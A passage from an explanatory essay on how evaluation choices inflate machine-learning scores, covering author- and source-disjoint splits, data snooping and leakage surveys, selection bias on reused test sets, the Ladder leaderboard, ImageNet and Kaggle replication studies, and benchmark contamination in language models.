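Little also suggests running both kinds of split and investigating any unexpected difference between the results. This doesn't take much extra work, and the gap between the results estimates K − N, the author difference in the decomposition at the start.

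### Large and small effects in other tasks

The size of the author difference depends on the model as well as the data. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to predict whether a language model had answered a question correctly. Their test, ScientistQA, contains several questions about the same people. One detector removes influential words from the question and measures how the model's preference between two answers changes. The other is a probe that reads the model's activations. The table gives AUCs for Llama-3.1-8B.

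| Questions | Detector | Random split | Person-disjoint split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those whose facts the model knows | Word removal | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Those whose facts the model knows | Probe | 0.904 | 0.765 |
| All | Word removal | 0.819 | 0.794 |
| All | Probe | 0.808 | 0.626 |

The two detectors perform almost equally well on a random split. When each person's work stays on one side of the split, the word-removal detector loses one to three points and the probe loses 14 to 18. The comparison is imperfect because the random-split figures come from single held-out sets and the others from cross-validation. The paper's text also gives slightly different numbers for the probe, including 0.730 instead of 0.765. Neither problem is large enough to explain why the probe drops so much more.

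A likely explanation is that the activations encode whom a question is about. If the language model is more accurate about some scientists than others, the person's identity helps predict whether the answer is right. The word-removal detector mostly compares two versions of the same question, which cancels some of the information specific to that person.

Separating authors had a small effect in a study of anxiety on Reddit. Utsa (2026), in *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features*, trained a linear classifier on 13 simple features, such as the rate of first-person pronouns. The classifier reached an F1 of 89.3% when no author appeared on both sides of the split and about 90% with a random split, a difference of 0.7 points.

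Utsa also states that random splits inflate scores by 5 to 10 points in authorship tasks. It cites a paper whose title is about extracting medical concepts from text, so the figure has no traceable source and should be disregarded. The study's own figure of 0.7 points is better evidence, but it comes from a case where having the same authors on both sides of the split could hardly affect scores. The 143,497 anxiety posts came from 86,880 people, fewer than two posts each on average, and the 13 coarse features do little to identify an author. The control posts also lacked consistent user identifiers, so it is unclear how well the split separated their authors.

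In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that judge whether a described case breaks a written rule, such as one on how long a company may keep personal data. About 68% of the test cases shared a rule with the training data, but restricting the test to unseen rules left AUC practically unchanged (0.962 and 0.956 for the two versions).

Accuracy also stayed the same when the team deleted the rule or replaced it with another, so the detectors were ignoring the rules, and the result doesn't show that they could apply unfamiliar ones. A classifier based only on word counts had an AUC of 0.896 on the same benchmark. Keeping each unit on one side of the split has no effect if the model doesn't use that unit, and the model may still be relying on a different shortcut.

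### How much information 50 posts by one author contain

Repeated authors also make a test score less certain. Suppose a test contains k authors with m posts each. Let σ² be the variance of a single result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), and r the correlation between the results for two posts by the same author. The sum of one author's results has the variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ²,

because it contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Dividing by m² gives the variance of that author's average, and dividing by k gives the variance of the average over all authors:

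(σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Without it, the formula would be the usual one for km independent posts. With m = 50 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so a test with 5,000 posts by 100 authors gives about as much information as 5,000/10.8 = 463 independent posts. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 5,000 independent posts.

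Adding more posts by the same authors helps very little. With 500 posts from each of the 100 authors, the effective number rises only from 463 to 496, and it cannot exceed k/r = 500. Spreading the original 5,000 posts over 200 authors would raise it to 862.

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and real values can be higher. Miller's two standard errors for the reading test DROP imply a correlation of about 0.5 between questions on the same passage, if every passage had the same number of questions. In the forum example, the correlation on new authors could approach 1, because a model that confuses a new author with someone in the training data may give all 50 posts the same label. A test on 20 such authors would contain 1,000 posts but provide little more information than 20 independent posts. Its standard error would be about 11 points, so a model that had learned nothing could easily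 score 60% by chance.

The design effect measures uncertainty about new authors, so it applies in full only when the test authors are a sample of the people whose work the model will be used on. It does not correct the bias of a random split. A developer who trains on other work by the test authors will get a biased performance estimate, even with a correct standard error.

### Choosing what to keep together

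Saeb and colleagues use the model's intended use to decide which unit to keep on one side of the split. Their three medical cases come first in the table below, and the same reasoning applies to the other rows.

| Intended use | Keep on one side |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing new patients | Everything from one patient |
| Predicting how a known patient will develop | Everything after a chosen date |
| Working in a new hospital | Everything from one hospital |
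| Naming the author of a text from a list of known authors | Every part of one work, task or project |
| Judging whether two texts have the same author | Everything by one author |
| Answering questions by new writers | Everything one annotator wrote |

The annotators who label or write a dataset's examples are easy to overlook, but if a few paid workers write most of the questions in a reading test, they are its authors. A worker might make wrong answers longer than right ones or reuse a favourite phrase. These habits can help a model even if each worker writes equal numbers of right and wrong answers, just as a familiar gait helped with the movement data. If the dataset records who wrote each example, an annotator-disjoint split shows how much of the score depends on having seen the same workers before.

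A model that identifies authors cannot be tested on an author-disjoint split, so developers separate whole works or, as in the tests on program code, tasks or folders. Avram and Ţurcaş (2026), in *CHiPS*, kept all parts of each work on the same side of the split when they tested methods for identifying ten Romanian authors. A classifier based on runs of two to five characters identified the correct author for all 58 held-out works. With so few works, a perfect score is still compatible with a true accuracy of about 95%. The classifier may also have used an edition's spelling or punctuation, which many works by one author can share.

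Separating works only helps if the dataset identifies them correctly. Avram and Ţurcaş audited a larger collection of Romanian stories and found duplicates, different versions of the same work, and texts that contained the author's name. Some had an inserted line giving the author and title. The collection also had 385 close matches with ROST, the 392-work dataset used for the main test. Anyone who trained on the larger collection and used ROST as an external test would mostly be testing on training texts.

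An author-disjoint split is possible when a model judges whether two texts have the same author, as the models of Mächtle and colleagues did. Developers should divide the authors between training and test sets before pairing the texts. Otherwise, a pair may combine a training author with a test author and belong in neither set.

### Topics that are new only in name

Even with new authors, two texts may look related because they share a subject. Researchers therefore often test authorship verification on topics that are missing from the training data. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, point out that topics with different labels can still overlap. Their data are fan fiction, sorted by the story each text is based on. A random selection of topics could put *Star Wars* in training and *Star Wars: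 The Clone Wars* in the test, or split two X-Men titles the same way.

To reduce this topic leakage, the team represented each topic by the average of its texts' embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The team first chose the topic least similar to the others, then repeatedly added the topic with the lowest leakage score, which is its average similarity to the chosen topics multiplied by its highest similarity to any of them. They stopped at 70 topics and discarded the rest.

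The scores changed little. A model given mainly content words, such as nouns, fell from an AUC of 0.961 on randomly chosen topics to 0.950 on the dissimilar ones, and a method based on character sequences fell from 0.966 to 0.964. The ranking of the five models became somewhat more consistent across test folds, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.86 to 0.92, though it was only 0.84 with 100 topics.

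An AUC of 0.950 from content words alone suggests that most of the topic shortcut remained. Even when the training and test sets cover different topics, topic can still indicate authorship within a test pair. If two texts by one person tend to share characters or themes, a model can learn that similar content means the same author, and that rule works just as well on new topics. Removing the shortcut would require pairs in which the same author writes about different things and different authors write about the same thing.

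### Near-duplicates and similarity-based splits

Some datasets contain families of related items without any record of who belongs to which. Proteins descend from common ancestors, and chemists make many variants of one promising molecule. Developers can then infer the groups from the data. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, do this in the following steps:

1. Link every two items whose similarity exceeds a threshold.
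2. Treat each set of items connected by a chain of links as one group, and keep it on one side of the split.
3. If chains join most of the dataset into one group, divide it into smaller, densely linked communities.
4. Delete any training item that still has a link to a test item.

They tested the method on 11,059 peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The models predicted how strongly each peptide inhibits the bacterium *E. coli*. The threshold was 50% sequence identity, which is roughly the share of positions that match when two sequences are aligned. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured strength, averaged over ten splits, with training sets of equal size.

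| Split | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.664 |
| Groups from MMseqs2, a standard clustering program | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Refnd | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The neural network's advantage disappeared with the strictest split, which suggests that the advantage came mostly from test peptides with close relatives in the training data. Splitting with MMseqs2 gave intermediate results because it left many test peptides with a training neighbour above the threshold.

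Lavertu and colleagues ran an even simpler check that needs no new split. They grouped the test peptides from one random split by their similarity to the nearest training peptide. The network's correlation was 0.729 for the 1,494 peptides with at least 80% identity and 0.498 for the 231 with at most 50%. The same trained model produced both figures, so differences in training can't explain the drop, although the distant peptides might be harder to predict for other reasons. The overall score on the random split mostly reflected the peptides similar to the training data because there were so many more of them.

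### When an author-disjoint test is too pessimistic

Lavertu and colleagues describe their lower scores as probably more realistic, but they had no deployment data to compare them with. A strict split can also underestimate performance. If a laboratory mostly studies variants of known peptides, a random split may give a more accurate estimate. Lavertu and colleagues recommend collecting a sample of the data people will use the model on and measuring each item's similarity to its nearest training item. The developer then chooses the similarity threshold for the split so that the test set's similarities have about the same distribution.

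The same reasoning applies to authors when deployment brings a mixture of known and new people. If a share q of the items comes from known authors, the expected score within the same source is

qK + (1 − q)N,

where K and N are again the scores for known and new authors. In the forum example, with K = 95% and N = 50%, a service that gets 80% of its posts from known authors would have an accuracy of 86%. An author-disjoint test would understate this by 36 points. But K keeps its value only as long as the authors' labels stay the same. If some of them recover from anxiety, a model that has memorised their old labels will be wrong about all their new posts.

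An author-disjoint test also tends to overestimate error when it leaves too few people for training. In the movement data, the error rate fell from 9% with 15 training subjects to 7% with 29. A developer who used the two-fold estimate and then trained the final model on all 30 people would overestimate its error by about two percentage points. Holding out fewer people at a time reduces this bias, but each test then gives a less reliable estimate. Varoquaux advises against leaving out one item or person at a time and recommends repeated splits with 10% to 20% of the data in the test.

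### New authors from the same source

An author-disjoint split does not affect the source difference, N − D, because the new authors still posted on the same website or visited the same hospital.

In the anxiety study, for example, Utsa labelled posts by the forum they appeared in. The anxiety posts came from three forums about anxiety, and half of the control posts came from AskReddit, where people ask other users questions. The most influential feature was the rate of first-person pronouns, which Utsa interprets as a sign of self-focused attention. But people asking strangers a general question have less reason to write "I" than people describing their own problems, whatever their state of mind. The new authors' posts in the test set had the same difference between forums, so an F1 of 89.3% is consistent with either explanation.

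Utsa also looked at transcripts of 35 clinical interviews. Nine of twelve features differed between distressed and other participants in the same direction as on Reddit, but only three of these differences were statistically significant in the interviews. This gives some support to individual features, although the interviews measured depression instead of anxiety. The study does not report the Reddit classifier's score on the interviews, so it does not measure a transfer gap.

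Tong and colleagues ran the unchanged detectors on 849 new questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. The probe's score, which had already fallen from 0.904 to 0.765 on questions about people not seen in training, fell to 0.677. The word-removal detector's score rose from 0.908 to 0.931. The new questions followed the same format as ScientistQA, and the team kept only those for which the language model had learned the facts about both candidate answers, which may have made them easier. Even so, the person-disjoint score was too high an estimate for the probe and slightly too low for the word-removal detector.

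## What is data snooping, and how much does it inflate scores?

An author-disjoint split or a left-out source gives a fair test only if nothing about the test data affects the model. If developers look at the test score, change the model and test it again, they gradually fit the model to the test items. This is one form of data snooping. Data snooping and sampling error together make up the estimation difference, R − K, in the decomposition at the start.

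### Test, temporal and selective snooping

Arp and colleagues divide data snooping into three kinds. One is test snooping, in which developers use the test data for something other than the final evaluation. For example, they may use the whole dataset to choose the most useful features before splitting it. Less visibly, developers of a text classifier that gives rare words more weight may include the test documents when they measure how rare each word is.

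In temporal snooping, developers ignore the dates in their data. A malware detector may then learn from variants that appeared only after the apps in its test set. Arp and colleagues also count the reuse of old public datasets as temporal snooping, because researchers who know a dataset from earlier papers can unintentionally build that knowledge into a new method.

Selective snooping means cleaning the data with information that nobody would have in practice. One example is leaving out apps that only a few virus scanners flag. The remaining malware is flagged by more scanners and is probably easier to recognise.

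To find out how common these mistakes are, the team reviewed 30 papers from ten years of the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper independently, a third helped settle disagreements, and the reviewers gave authors the benefit of the doubt. Data snooping was at least partly present in 73% of the papers. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90%. The team chose the papers to cover a range of topics, so these percentages are a rough guide to how common the mistakes are in the field. They don't measure how wrong the scores were.

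### Leakage across the sciences

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews of this kind from other disciplines. They found 22 papers that documented leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 studies. By May 2024, the running list on their Princeton University website, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, affecting 648 studies.

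The totals depend on which fields have been reviewed. One review of legal research, which found errors in 156 of 171 studies, accounts for nearly a quarter of the 648 affected studies. Among reviews of at least 50 studies, the affected share ranges from 15% in a brain imaging review to 91% in the legal one. Kapoor and Narayanan describe their total as a lower bound because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

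Their definition of leakage is also wider than data snooping. Four of their eight types are failures to separate training and test data: having no test set, preparing both sets together, selecting features on both, and leaving duplicates in both. A fifth is using illegitimate features, such as predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it. In the other three types, the test set does not match the scientific claim, because it contains earlier data than the training set, includes people who are also in the training set, or is an unrepresentative sample. These three types overlap with the author and source differences.

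Leakage can determine which method appears best. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers on predicting civil wars, all of which had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. One team had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two had reused a dataset with values filled in this way, and the fourth had used proxies for the outcome as inputs. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected them, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression in any of the four cases.

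### Training a malware detector on the future

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi et al., 2018) measured the effect of temporal snooping on two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. DREBIN is the detector discussed in the comparison of app markets. MaMaDroid is a random forest that uses the order in which an app's functions call each other. The table gives F1 scores for malware.

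| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random ten-fold cross-validation over all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of closely related variants. Random cross-validation is likely to put at least one variant of every family into the training data, whereas a detector in use keeps encountering new ones. A family therefore has the same effect here as an author in the previous section. The third row also involves a shortcut. If the harmless apps are newer than the malicious ones, a detector can tell the two apart by checking for functions that older versions of Android did not have.

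Training on future apps explains only part of the fall from 0.91 to 0.58. In cross-validation, the detectors trained on nine tenths of three years of apps, but in the last row they trained only on apps from 2014. They then ran for two years without retraining, and a company that updated its detector every month would probably see a smaller drop. The detectors also did much worse on old apps after training on newer ones, so a time gap can lower scores in either direction.

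A high proportion of malware in the data can hide these effects. The original MaMaDroid paper reported an F1 of up to 0.99 on data that were 86% malicious. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware in both training and test data, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 in cross-validation and 0.96 with the dates in the right order, while DREBIN scored 0.98 and 0.94. A program that calls every app malicious would score 2 × 0.9/(1 + 0.9) = 0.95 on the same data, and neither detector was clearly better than that with the dates in order. The small drops are therefore weak evidence that time makes little difference.

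Even the lowest scores in the table may be slightly too high. The team counted an app as harmless if no virus scanner flagged it and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they drew from, to avoid putting detectors designed for a different threshold at a disadvantage. But by the criteria of Arp and colleagues, leaving them out is selective snooping, because a detector in use has to judge those apps too.

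*TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the earlier study with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, again found that performance could fall by up to 50%. It also covered malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where the data changed less over time. How much ignoring dates inflates scores depends on how quickly the data change. Verma found that splitting the Reuters fake-news collection by date barely lowered scores.

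### The best of 100 useless classifiers

Developers can also inflate a score without ever training on the wrong data, simply by trying many models on one test set and reporting the best. The size of this selection bias follows from the standard error. Suppose that 100 classifiers guess "yes" or "no" at random, and that the test has 1,000 items. Each classifier has a true accuracy of 50%, and its score has a standard error of

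sqrt(0.5 × 0.5/1,000) = 0.0158,

or 1.6 percentage points. The scores follow an approximately normal distribution around 50%. Let Φ(z) be the probability that one score lies less than z standard errors above the average. If the classifiers guess independently, the probability that all 100 scores stay below that level is Φ(z) to the power of 100, which reaches one half at z = 2.46. The highest score is therefore as likely as not to lie at least 2.46 standard errors above 50%. Its expected value is slightly higher, at 2.51 standard errors, so the best of the 100 classifiers should score about

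50 + 2.51 × 1.58 = 54.0%.

On a new test set, it would go back to 50%.

A simple bound shows how the bias grows with the number of classifiers, k. Let M be the largest of k normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard error σ. For any positive t,

exp(t × E[M]) ≤ E[exp(tM)] ≤ k × exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality. The second holds because the exponential of the largest error cannot exceed the sum of the exponentials of all k errors. Taking logarithms, dividing by t and choosing t = sqrt(2 ln k)/σ gives

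E[M] ≤ σ × sqrt(2 ln k).

For 100 classifiers, the bound is 4.8 points and the expected value is 4.0. The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts because k appears only inside a logarithm. It shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the test size, because σ does.

| Useless classifiers tried | Expected best score, 1,000 items | Expected best score, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
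| 10 | 52.4% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 51.6% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 51.9% |

The bias is usually smaller for more accurate models. At a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error on 1,000 items is 0.7 points, so the best of 100 equally good models would score about 1.7 points too high. If one model is several standard errors better than the rest, it will score highest on nearly any test set, and its score will have almost no selection bias.

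Small datasets with many features are far more vulnerable. Suppose researchers have 100 patients and 10,000 yes/no measurements, none of them related to the disease. The standard error is now 5 points, so the measurement that best matches the diagnosis will agree with it in about 69% of the patients. If the researchers pick this measurement before splitting the data, it will also agree with about 69% of the diagnoses in the test set. The list at Princeton University includes a review of genomics, a field with this kind of data, in which 23 of 41 studies had selected features on the training and test data together.

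### Why similar models overfit a test set less

The calculation for 100 classifiers assumes that their errors are independent, but real models tend to fail on the same items. A test set that happens to contain many easy images raises every model's score, which does not help any one model outrank the others.

Suppose that the scores of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Each score's error then consists of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part is zero on average and is the same for every model, so only the individual parts influence which model wins. The expected excess of the best of 100 equally good models falls to

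2.51 × σ × sqrt(1 − ρ).

With a correlation of 0.75, the bias in the example would halve, from 4 points to 2.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured the similarity of 66 ImageNet models by counting how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. This happened for 85% of the images on average, compared with the 62% expected if the models made their mistakes independently.

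If two models are each right with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, their expected agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). The 66 models had an average accuracy of 75.6%, so an agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59, which would reduce the selection bias by about a third. The bias is small either way because the test set has 50,000 images. The best of 66 equally good models would score about 0.5 points too high if their errors were independent, and about 0.3 points too high with this correlation.

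Mania and colleagues also calculated how many models researchers could test on 50,000 images and still be 95% sure that every score was within one point of the truth. The limit was 257,397 models when they ignored similarity between the models, and about four times that when they accounted for it. This guarantee applies when researchers choose all the models before seeing any scores.

### What a leaderboard reveals

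Researchers use test scores to decide what to try next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how a contestant could exploit such scores on Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests. Kaggle publishes the test items without their labels, and contestants submit lists of predicted labels. The contestant submits many random lists, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each item.

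Each list that the contestant keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 items and 1,000 random lists, the highest-scoring list should get about 52.6%, but the vote should get about 61%. Because the lists are random, the vote would still score 50% on other items. The bias from this kind of attack can grow with sqrt(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items, while the bias from choosing the best of k lists grows with sqrt(ln(k)/n).

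Blum and Hardt designed a leaderboard, called the Ladder, that gives away less information. It handles each submission as follows:

1. Compare the submission's score with the best score published so far.
2. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

Suppose the margin is one point and the best published accuracy is 80%. Contestants who score 79.2%, 80.6% or 80.9% all see "80%", while one who scores 82.1% sees "82%". The contestant in the attack can no longer tell which random lists were slightly better than chance. With this margin, the published score can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions there are, which limits how much contestants can learn about the labels.

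With a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), whatever strategy contestants use. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, and it requires withholding the scores of weaker submissions from contestants.

Blum and Hardt also developed a version that sets the margin automatically, based on how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. They simulated the attack on a test with 4,000 public labels. The ordinary leaderboard became strongly biased, but the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from picking the best of the random lists. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a contest on photo quality, and the Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten. That contest had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does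 little harm, but not that it was needed.

Researchers may unintentionally protect public benchmarks in a similar way. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous record, and ignore small differences, they are roughly following the Ladder's rules.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests

By 2019, researchers had tested models on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues checked whether this repeated use had made the test sets less reliable. They built new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original image sources and labelling instructions. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set.

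Later models tended to lose less accuracy than earlier ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much simpler method that predates modern neural networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. If repeated tuning to the old test sets had caused these drops, the later models should have lost the most, because they came after more rounds of tuning.

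The best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's nearly doubled. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model that can reconcile these error rates with the drops in accuracy. Every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the classifier is right with probability Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are all harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) should fall by the same amount for every classifier. It fell by 0.45 for both of these. The drops are therefore what one would expect from harder images alone, without an extra penalty for the newer model. The experiment can't rule out that test-set reuse had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

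ImageNet provides direct evidence that the choice of images matters. Paid workers viewed each candidate image, and its selection frequency is the share of them who said it matched its label. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, each with a different rule for selection frequency.

| Images chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
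|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies in the old test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Those with the highest frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Even after the researchers removed incorrectly labelled images from all three sets, the selection rule alone changed accuracy by 14 points. But the old test images averaged a frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so the matched set should have been about as easy as the old one.

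Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found out why the new test set was harder. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the measured frequencies were noisy. Many of the new candidate images were unclear, and some of these got high frequencies by luck. This was less likely for the old test images, which had already passed one selection for clarity. So when an old and a new image had the same measured frequency, the new one tended to be less clear and therefore harder.

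Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the effect with a case in which the true frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in the old test and Beta(α, β) in the pool. If n workers judge each image, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched test set resembles the old test, and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 4/14 of the matched test set, or 29%, would be no clearer than the pool.

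They then asked 40 workers about each image. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the first measurement had put the new images slightly ahead. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 of the 11.7 points lost remained unexplained. Harder images therefore account for most of the drop, and because they are harder for every model, they can lower all the scores without changing the models' ranking much. The decomposition counts this part of the drop as a source difference, even though the team had followed the original recipe as closely as it could.

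A similar experiment with text supports the same conclusion. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) rebuilt the test set for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and found no sign of overfitting after more than five years of reuse. But the same models did much worse on questions about texts from other domains.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

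A rebuilt test set always differs a little from the original, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reuse. Kaggle contests usually avoid this problem by splitting the test items at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores during the contest, but their private scores stay hidden until the end and decide the winner. If contestants overfit the public part, their private scores should be lower than their public scores.

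Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests that used accuracy, most of the average differences were within 2 points of zero, and they were positive about as often as negative, as chance would produce. The largest of these contests had 35,247 submissions and a public test of 249,344 items, and its two scores were almost identical.

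Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the test data at random. Three others had small test sets, one with 90 public items and two with 100 and 209 private items. The fifth had about 4,000 items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people, so the design effect described in the previous section applies. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting through reuse.

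There was some overfitting. Among the top 10% of submissions to a contest on insurance purchases, public accuracy was about one point too high. In several large contests, statistically significant gaps between the two scores were more common than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions. However, the statistical test treated related submissions as independent, and with 200,000 items even a trivial difference is detectable.

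Data snooping may also inflate scores less on Kaggle than on public benchmarks. Contestants know that the hidden score decides the prize, so they have a reason not to chase small gains on the public leaderboard. Researchers who publish their best result on a public benchmark don't face this final check on hidden data.

The private part of the test protects against snooping, but it comes from the same source as the public part and the training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to find signals from extraterrestrial intelligence in radio recordings. The organisers had added artificial signals to real recordings, but computed them with less numerical precision. This left tiny differences in the averages and standard deviations that were enough to identify the recordings with a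 signal. A random split puts such a shortcut in both parts, so the private score would not show that a model relied on it.

The leakage surveys and the studies of test reuse mostly concern different situations, which helps explain why they seem to disagree about how much harm snooping does. ImageNet and the larger Kaggle contests have thousands of test items, and developers learn little from them except a score. Many of the studies in the leakage surveys had small datasets or used the test data directly to choose features or fill in missing values, and some had no separate test data.

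### Test items in a language model's training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include benchmark questions and their answers. Sculley and colleagues call this contamination. They report that every major language model they tested contained detailed information about Kaggle's standard test datasets. This shows that the models were trained on the data or descriptions of them, but not how much this raised their scores.

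Contamination has also affected one of the best-known tests of AI programming. In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real software projects, had lost its value. The research group Epoch AI gives the two reasons in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026): models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The first flaw can raise a model's score and the second lowers it, so a published score could be too high or too low.

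Contamination differs from selection bias in how much information gets through. With selection bias, the model never sees the test items, and developers learn only how well each version did. With contamination, the answers themselves can influence the model's parameters. Suppose that a model has seen a share c of the test items, and that its accuracy is s on those items and u on the others. Its score is then too high by

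c × (s − u).

If a model has seen 20% of the test items and gets 90% of those right, but only 50% of the rest, it will score 58% instead of 50%. A test ten times as large would reduce selection bias by about two thirds, but contamination would still add eight points if the model had seen the same share of the items.

Selection bias also needs many attempts, while contamination can inflate the score of the first model tested. Because each developer collects its own training data, contamination can affect competing models very differently. It can therefore rank the wrong model first even when the test is large. Limiting feedback, as the Ladder does, doesn't help once the questions and answers are online.

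Sculley and colleagues propose a strict rule that treats an evaluation as leaked as soon as somebody puts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Nobody could then reuse a test, so other researchers could no longer repeat an evaluation exactly. The team accepts this drawback and recommends contests as a steady supply of new tasks. All of its members worked at Kaggle, which has an interest in that conclusion, but their paper also lists many leaks in carefully run contests.

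A less drastic check is to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training data ends. Choi and colleagues collected recent GitHub code for this reason when they tested chatbots on authorship. A lower score on the newer items suggests contamination, but the newer items may also be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. Researchers can help separate the two explanations by testing an older model whose training data ended before either set of items appeared. If its score falls by a similar amount, the newer items are probably harder.

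## Does the model that wins on the test split also win on new data?

A developer can still use inflated test scores to choose between two models if both scores are inflated by about the same amount. But if the scores fall unevenly on new data, they can produce a ranking reversal, in which the model that scored lower on the test split scores higher on the new data.

### When a drop in scores changes the order

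Suppose model A scores 95% on the in-distribution test split and model B scores 92%. If both lose 15 points on new data, they score 80% and 77%, and A is still the better choice. If A loses 20 points and B loses 14, they score 75% and 78%, and a developer who chose A for its test score has picked the wrong model.

Let a and b be the two scores on the test split, and g_A and g_B the two transfer gaps. On the new data, A leads B by

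(a − b) − (g_A − g_B).

The order therefore reverses only if A's transfer gap exceeds B's by more than A's lead on the test split. If both models lose 40 points, A stays ahead. If A led by one point and loses three while B loses one, B moves ahead.

Some of the experiments described earlier meet this condition. In Verma's fake-news test, DistilBERT led the linear model by 0.008 in F1, but on new topics its F1 fell by 0.556 more than the linear model's did. Two of the authorship models that Mächtle and colleagues tested also swapped ranks.

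### Spearman rank correlation

For more than two models, researchers often summarise the change in order with the Spearman rank correlation. They rank the models on each test and take the difference d between each model's two ranks. If there are n models and no ties, the correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²)/(n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

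A high rank correlation between test-split scores and new-data scores means that the test split separates good models from bad ones, but the winner may still change. With five models, swapping the top two gives a Spearman correlation of ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. With 20 models, ρ is still 0.985 if the winner drops to fifth place and the next four each move up by one.

A related measure, the Pearson correlation, uses the scores themselves and describes how closely the points lie to a straight line. Its square, R², is the share of the variation in one score that can be predicted from the other with a straight line.

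### Evidence for a stable order

Models ranked in nearly the same order on the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests as on the originals. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely this pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and scored each on an in-distribution test split and on data from a different process. They then plotted each model as a point, with one score on each axis.

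| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
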